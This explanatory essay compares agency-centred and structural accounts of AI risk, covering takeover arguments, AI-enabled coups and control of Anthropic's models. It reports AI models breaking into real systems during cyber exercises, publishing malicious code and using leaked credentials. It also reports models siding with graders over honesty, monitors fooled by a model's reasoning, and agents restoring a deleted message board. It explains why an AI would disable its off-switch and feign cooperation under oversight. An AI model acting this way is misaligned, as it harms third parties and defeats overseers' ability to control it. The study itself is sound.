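# Who Controls Advanced AI: Agency-Centred and Structural Accounts of AI Risk

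## What it means to say that someone, or no one, controls AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to run much of the economy, the state and the military, and people who study its risks disagree about who or what would then be in control. An agency-centred account of AI risk traces harm to the goals or choices of an identifiable agent, such as an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended or a small group of people using AI to seize power. A structural account traces harm to conditions that would persist if any one agent behaved differently, such as incentives, competition between companies and states, weak institutions, and technical systems so closely connected that nobody directs the whole.

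Both accounts can describe the same event. In a hypothetical case, five companies sell AI systems that balance supply and demand on electricity grids. One January, one company's system blacks out most of a continent. Engineers need five weeks to restore power, and several hundred thousand people die of cold or in hospitals without electricity.

One version of this story centres on an agent, which could be the AI system itself. Its developers trained it to keep a reliability score high, and it learned to protect the score at the expense of the supply. When engineers tried to take over by hand, which would have lowered the score, the system locked them out. The agent could instead be the company's chief executive, who read her test team's warnings and shipped the product anyway.

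Another account of the deaths starts years earlier. Grid operators had dismissed the staff who could run the network by hand, because operators that kept such staff charged more and lost customers. All five suppliers had cut testing from a year to two months, because contracts went to whoever delivered first. The regulator employed nobody who could read the test results. If the company at fault had gone bankrupt the previous summer, a rival would have won the contract with a product no better tested. Both accounts could be true in every detail, but they differ over what would have had to change to prevent the deaths.

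### Three senses of control

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which covers at least three abilities. Command is the ability to give orders that others carry out. The chief executive has it over her staff and, until January, had it over the product. Stopping power is the ability to halt or undo a process, and the grid engineers nominally had it. Incentive-setting is the ability to fix the rewards and penalties under which other people act. In the blackout story, the regulator, the large customers and the investors each had some of this ability, but none had enough to change the terms alone.

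An actor can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A government might have the legal power to close every data centre on its territory but be unable to use that power, because payrolls, hospitals and air defence depend on those data centres. So "no one controls AI" could mean that AI systems do not follow instructions, that nobody can switch them off without doing too much harm, or that no participant sets the terms of the competition. Evidence that an AI system follows instructions faithfully is relevant only to the first of these claims.

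Responsibility for a risk is a separate question from control. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The survey defined an actor's responsibility for a risk by its obligation to lead, its capability to act and its causal contribution to the harm. The experts placed the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. These findings are consistent, because a company can be responsible for a risk that it would struggle to reduce alone. As Saeri and colleagues explain, a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large.

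### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the structural vocabulary in AI governance goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). When the article appeared, analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone spreads a faked video to disrupt an election. An accident meant that an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

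Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm. The remedies then focus on that step too, and include ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. The causal chain is often much longer, so they proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI shapes its (often competitive) environment and how that environment shapes AI.

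AI's effect on structure is less intuitive than the reverse. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. Suppose AI lets one state process data well enough to track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Even if the rival wants only to defend itself, it now has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the ability to retaliate. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system malfunctioned or fired a weapon.

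The historical model for this is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking train schedules forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as their designers intended. A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest version of this claim, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Historians have never settled the question, which a contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), a forum on diplomatic history, still called vexed.

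Claims that a process has become unstoppable deserve some suspicion when they come from the people running it. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send his whole army east, against Russia. According to HistoryNet, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions and that the arrangements, once settled, could not change. He did not mention that planners had also prepared an attack to the east, or that the yearly railway exercises included rerouting. The switch might not have worked, but the Kaiser, who had command, believed he had no power to stop the plan, partly because Moltke told him so.

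Structure also affects AI, as existing pressures produce harms that look at first like simple accidents or misuse. The 2019 article gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

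The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal investigator, later published the full accident report, which corrects part of this account. The NTSB found that the car had two braking systems, and that Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in one because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Uber's system could brake, but it waited one second after recognising an emergency because the company worried about false alarms. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

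So the story of engineers trading safety for appearances is too simple, though the report contains plenty of other evidence for a structural reading. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside them. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). Yet the board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*). Criminal liability also fell on the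 operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023); prosecutors had declined to charge the company.

The three-way division has since become standard, though the labels vary. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (IISD, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*). Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by whether primary responsibility lies with people, with the AI system or with interactions that no single actor intended, and add that most real cases will mix them. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the two directions and adds feedback loops between them, arguing that the loop is often more dangerous than whatever started it.

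### The one-agent test

For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the perspectives differ most in the changes they lead us to imagine. People thinking about misuse imagine a malicious person with different motives or less access, while people thinking about accidents imagine a more patient or more competent engineer. In both cases, the danger falls considerably because one agent behaves differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe made the point again using the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to find one agent who would have averted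 any of these by behaving differently.

Call this the one-agent test: would changing a single agent's behaviour change the level of risk much?

The Tempe crash shows that the answer depends on what counts as the risk and what counts as the agent. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If the risk is that one death, the test identifies her. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, its infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year, and research consistently finds that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures. Replacing her would hardly have changed the chance of a similar crash, but changing how Uber operated would have lowered it. Uber afterwards restored the second operator, left Volvo's automatic braking on and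 removed the one-second delay, and when it simulated the crash with newer software, the car stopped in time. For most purposes a firm is an agent too, though whether a whole market could be one is more contentious.

A calculation makes the test more exact. Suppose five laboratories are developing powerful AI, and each has an independent 30% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of disaster. Removing one laboratory lowers that to 76%. Keeping all five but halving each one's chance to 15%, perhaps through a safety rule that binds them all, lowers it to 56%, a reduction almost four times as large.

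Those results depend partly on the assumption of independence, which is a strong one because laboratories hire from one another, copy one another's methods and react to one another's plans.

| Assumption | Risk with five laboratories | Risk after one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 30% chance | 83% | 76% |
| One has an 80% chance, the others 4% each; the reckless one leaves | 83% | 15% |
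| All share one flaw and fail together or not at all | 30% | 30% |
| The other four rush to win the leaver's customers, and each one's chance rises to 35% | 83% | 82% |
| The other four relax, and each one's chance falls to 20% | 83% | 59% |

In the case of the reckless laboratory, there are still five competitors and the total risk is still 83%, but nearly all of it comes from one competitor, so counting competitors cannot show that a risk is structural. Dependence between risks also matters when reading real estimates. The experts in the 2025 survey gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that inference, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a joint figure.

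The test also comes in degrees. Seven points off the probability of a disaster is a small share of 83, and it would still justify enormous effort if the disaster were human extinction. No threshold divides "much" from "not much". This fits the advice of Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, who treat structure as a way of looking at any risk and think it a mistake to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They would rather ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk. (They also equate the avalanche idea with what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps.)

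The test also doesn't settle who deserves blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world. He prefers "structural". A reader replied that calling a risk "structural" excuses people even more, since it suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. The reader has a point about how the word sounds, but a laboratory whose departure would lower the total risk by only seven points is still running a 30% chance of disaster.

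### Who holds which view

The most familiar agency-centred view is that one or more AI systems could gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, an outcome known as AI takeover. This view is based on the idea of a machine agent far more capable than any human, which Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute associates with Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. A related group worries more about the people who might command such a system.

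Few of these writers ignore structure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2022) makes a takeover argument but relies on competition to explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith also grants that a single decision to deploy may not raise the risk much, as with a single source of carbon emissions. Krueger finds race dynamics and corner-cutting throughout Yudkowsky's stories of doom. A writer can hold an agency-centred view of what would do the harm and a structural view of why somebody built it.

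Structural critics within AI safety go further and argue that harm does not require a hostile agent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing influence as AI takes over their roles, which can happen without any deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. Outside the field, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) applied the structural approach to AI ethics and classed the AI race as a systemic risk. Many economists and policy analysts see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and other critics start from the power firms have over workers and the public.

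Accelerationists hold that technological and economic acceleration cannot or should not be restrained. Those who say it cannot resemble structural critics, since both deny that any single agent is in control, but the two disagree about what people could achieve by acting together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that states could sometimes change a dangerous situation by agreement, at least for a while, and gave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as examples.

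## How an AI system could take control

The argument that an AI takeover could happen, and that people could not reverse it, has five steps.

First, companies build capable AI systems that can plan. Such a system would beat the best people at some kinds of work that bring power, like scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and it would choose its actions by predicting their results. Here, a system has a goal if its choices reliably push towards some outcome, whether or not it has any experiences.

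An AI system's goal can differ from the one its developers had in mind. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, not by writing goals into them, and several different goals can lead to the same score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways for this to go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows a reading that nobody intended, much as a law can have loopholes. In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal may be perfect, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later.

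The third step is that power, including money, computing capacity and freedom from interference, helps with almost any goal. The grid-balancing system in the opening example locked out its engineers because a manual takeover would have lowered its score. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but a 20% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes.

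The same arithmetic explains why the fourth step, a failure of oversight, matters so much. If the overseers would certainly shut the system down if they caught it at the switch, the attempt is worth making only when the chance of getting caught is below 20%. A system that plans well would therefore cooperate while oversight was good, looking exactly like a system with the intended goal, and stop cooperating when oversight weakened.

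Finally, the AI systems need an advantage so large that nobody can reverse it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists some ways to get one, such as breaking into computers, running many copies on stolen or rented hardware, paying people to do physical work, and taking over automated factories. It also lists obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, much of science needs laboratories, and a system that outperforms every individual could still lose to large organisations equipped with AI that works as intended. But a planning system with the wrong goal might, unlike radioactive contamination, work against the people trying to clean up after it.

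### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith turned a version of this argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a rough probability. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

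| Premise | Probability | Running product | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Technology |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Structure |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Technology and structure |
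| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | AI agents and structure |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | AI agents and structure |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Values |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. He treats all these numbers as rough. Pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave him results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The first premise also predates the systems it describes. For anyone who thinks suitable systems already exist, its probability becomes 100%, which raises the 2021 product to about 8%.

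The second premise is about structure alone. Carlsmith uses tables to explain what he means by "incentive". If people will buy tables, and only flammable ones can be made, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones. The next three premises also involve structure. Developers might misjudge a doubtful system, but Carlsmith also expects the least responsible of them to deploy first and the rest to face pressure to follow. Safety methods that are expensive or reduce capability would also put the people who use them at a disadvantage, including people trying to contain somebody else's dangerous system.

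The result of the one-agent test therefore depends on which agent changes. This catastrophe would not happen if the AI systems had the intended goals, but if a single developer became more careful, another would probably deploy something similar, and the risk might hardly change.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity at nearly every mental task.

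Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training normally gives an AI system goals its developers did not intend. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but they cannot tell from those numbers what drives its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sweetness enough to invent calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence's goals to differ about as much from what it was trained to do, and they think few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive.

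They also argue that humanity gets only one try, because methods tested on systems too weak to take over must work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. The book includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developers, as an illustration rather than a forecast. They think it is easier to predict who would win than how, just as one can expect a chess program to beat an amateur without knowing its moves.

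Most of the disagreement concerns Carlsmith's premises three to five. Setting those to 100% and keeping his figures for the others raises his estimate of the risk from 5% to 49%. The comparison with evolution is not enough to justify that change, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results, change the training and test again. The claim that developers get only one try is harder to answer. It depends on a fairly sharp boundary between systems that cannot take over and systems that can, and on lessons learned from the first group failing to apply to the second.

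In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the killing to the AI, but the "anyone" in the title is a structural claim. They don't think stopping one laboratory would prevent the deaths, so they want every country to stop building such an AI.

### Intelligence without agency

Bengio and colleagues share much of this worry but think developers could avoid the first step. They separate intelligence, which they associate with understanding the world, from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees, so developers can reduce the danger from an agent by narrowing its knowledge, limiting what it can do or shortening the period over which it can plan. On this account, an agent is most dangerous when it has a goal, broad knowledge, broad reach and a long planning horizon.

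Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will work, the system would give a probability and its reasons, and would do nothing to make the answer come true. Even a system that only makes forecasts could influence events, as when a published election forecast changes votes. They would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the forecaster does not exist or has no effect. They would also fix a training objective with one best solution, independent of any interaction with the real world, so that more computing power brings the system closer to that solution.

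They propose using such a system to speed up research, to help design more advanced AI safely, and to act as a guardrail. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

This remains a research plan, and a question-answering system can easily become part of an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some aim, take that action and ask again, or write a short program that does this. The second premise also still holds, because customers want AI that does things. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this by designing the guardrail for a society that builds agents anyway.

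### Evidence that training can instil the wrong goal

Researchers can now test the second step, the wrong goal, by experiment. A trained system can produce the right output for the wrong reason, as when a game-playing program earned rewards for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead. A more general wrong reason could arise in language models. Much of modern training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and looked for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can detect reward-seeking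 just by watching the model.

So they changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Writing *f* for a style, *G* for the grader and *D* for the other authority, the basic measure is

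rate of *f* when *G* prefers *f* and *D* opposes it − rate of *f* when *D* prefers *f* and *G* opposes it.

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied the measure to four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late snapshots, while the results for conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

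They then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78.

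This is good evidence that ordinary training can strengthen a goal nobody intended, though it comes from one run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also partly failed with a different model, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests after the researchers deliberately trained it to please users.

It is less certain that reward-seeking leads to power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as pursuing high reward on the current episode, which would give it little use for power next year. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes using a small amount of resources to satisfy such motivations, so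 that the AI has less to gain from disempowering its developers. But Bengio and colleagues argue that if a system could seize the mechanism that issues its rewards, the best way to maximise reward would be to seize it and then defend itself. The risk depends largely on whether a model stops pursuing reward when the task ends, which the July study did not measure.

### The Claude incidents

More evidence came from tests that went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Each began as a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

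In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for the fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

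This is a small instance of the third step, since the model sought money, accounts and passwords because they were useful for the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four incidents.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic had accepted such statements in July, when it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later tested them. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the run, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share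 of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. They took different forms in other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Yet when investigators gave this model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four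 turns of losing its original target, which would be odd behaviour for a system with a hidden reason to break out.

The incidents are strong evidence that a model can do serious harm while pursuing a narrow task, but only weak evidence about takeover. No model gained anything resembling lasting power, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. The incidents also don't rule out wider aims in other systems. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its findings cover only those four cases.

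Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July after deliberately allowing internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), lists 19 instances in 122 attempts across two challenges. None of the 19 succeeded or caused any known real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes another case of coordination, in which agents re-created a shared message board after the company running them had deleted it and revoked their credentials.

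Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The company worried that this practice made the model lazy, and employees found the other version much more usable. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released the more usable one. It now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The case resembles Carlsmith's third premise on a small scale, because the riskier system was more attractive to deploy.

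### Objections and replies

Carlsmith partly shares many people's distrust of forecasts with this many steps. He suspects that specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he admits that most of the people he talks to about AI already worry about it. But splitting a forecast into premises can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the combined probability, and a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask which step would have to fail for humanity to survive.

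Another objection is that intelligence does not automatically bring power. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Clever people don't usually rule countries either. The usual reply is that an AI system could copy itself, and the copies could share information and coordinate better than human groups do. This could give them a large advantage, but they would still need computers, factories and laboratories. That is one reason Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to permanent disempowerment.

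The objection with the most evidence behind it is that failures would come early, while they were still small, and people would correct them. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear proliferation than actually happened. Something similar may be under way with AI. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer. (The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was.)

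Correction depends on noticing the problem, however, and Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of the company's monitoring systems, a Claude model that read the transcript, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it too accepted the written reasoning about a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still judged it very unlikely that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that the company had missed.

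Correction also takes time, and Carlsmith thinks it is most likely to fail if AI begins to automate AI research and capabilities rise very quickly. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how close that is in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

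## How a small group of people could take control

The takeover argument depends on AI systems having goals that nobody intended, but people could also seize power using systems that obey every instruction. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses AI to take power illegitimately, for instance by ignoring an election result or turning an army against the government it serves.

A small group trying to take control without AI needs help from many people. People have to drive the tanks, guard the prisoners and keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. But the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed after three days.

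Suppose a plot needs 30 people in key positions, each with a 95% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With three people, it is about 86%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because officers watch one another and many want to be on the winning side. Even so, AI could remove much of the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate. A plot would need fewer people, and copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so a thousand copies might be little more likely to stop it than one.

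### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the main analysis of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson also discussed in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They think advanced AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy, and describe three ways it might happen.

A head of government or a military commander could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, but an AI system has whatever loyalties its training and instructions give it. The leader could justify the change without revealing a plot, because automation can save money and speed up decisions, and a rival state may be automating too.

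The people who build AI systems could instead give them a hidden loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Tests could miss such a loyalty just as they can miss an unintended goal, though somebody would have chosen the loyalty. It could spread if a company used one model to help train the next, or if several ministries and armed services bought the same model.

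Finally, a few people could keep the best systems for themselves. If a company's newest model were far better than any other at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, the company's executives, or officials who had taken charge of the project, could use it to gain power before anyone else had a comparable system for defence. This would be most dangerous once AI had begun to automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then mean a very large difference in capability.

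These methods suit different people. A company executive has no army, so he would probably need hidden loyalties in systems that an army buys. A president already commands an army but may depend on a company for the AI.

### Who controls Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, filed to sell shares to the public. The filing describes who would hold formal power over the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that there are five classes of share and that the public can buy only one of them.

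| Holder | Formal power under the proposed structure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| The seven co-founders, through one jointly owned share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three directors | If most founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders; it expires once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
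| Ordinary shareholders, including the public | The other 49.9% | Generally cannot change the outcome of a vote |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one | Can convert their shares to voting ones only by selling them to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its members, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but their special share would keep its 50.1% no matter how little stock they owned. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

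Anthropic's management controls Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to train and deploy the models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot cast the founders' vote alone.

The trust can intervene only indirectly, by replacing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This takes time and works only if the trustees learn that something is wrong. The trust's board majority can also lapse. In April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but by October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the chief executive as breaking ties under the rules before the share offering. Employees would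 also have a small check. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a rule that lets a board committee reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and send the decision to a staff vote.

Incentives come largely from outside the company. Public shareholders could not outvote the founders, but investors can decline to buy shares and customers can choose another model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit, but it still needs revenue.

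These checks would constrain an executive who asked the board to approve something outrageous. They would do much less to prevent hidden loyalties, because a few people with access to a model's training could try to insert one without a vote. Finding it would depend on security, audits and colleagues who noticed and objected.

Employees' support can matter more than formal authority. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company reinstated him within days after nearly all its employees threatened to leave. They had that influence because OpenAI was worth little without them. If AI did most of a company's research, a walkout would be easier to ignore, both for a conscientious board and for an executive planning a coup.

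### Who controls Claude inside the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who controls a model after it is delivered. The best account of the facts is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

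On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

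The two remaining bans matter for coups because they cover work for which a would-be ruler has traditionally needed soldiers, police and informers. But Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The court found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company could not see the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, therefore had the power to direct and stop the deployed Claude. Anthropic could complain of a broken contract or decline to supply the next model.

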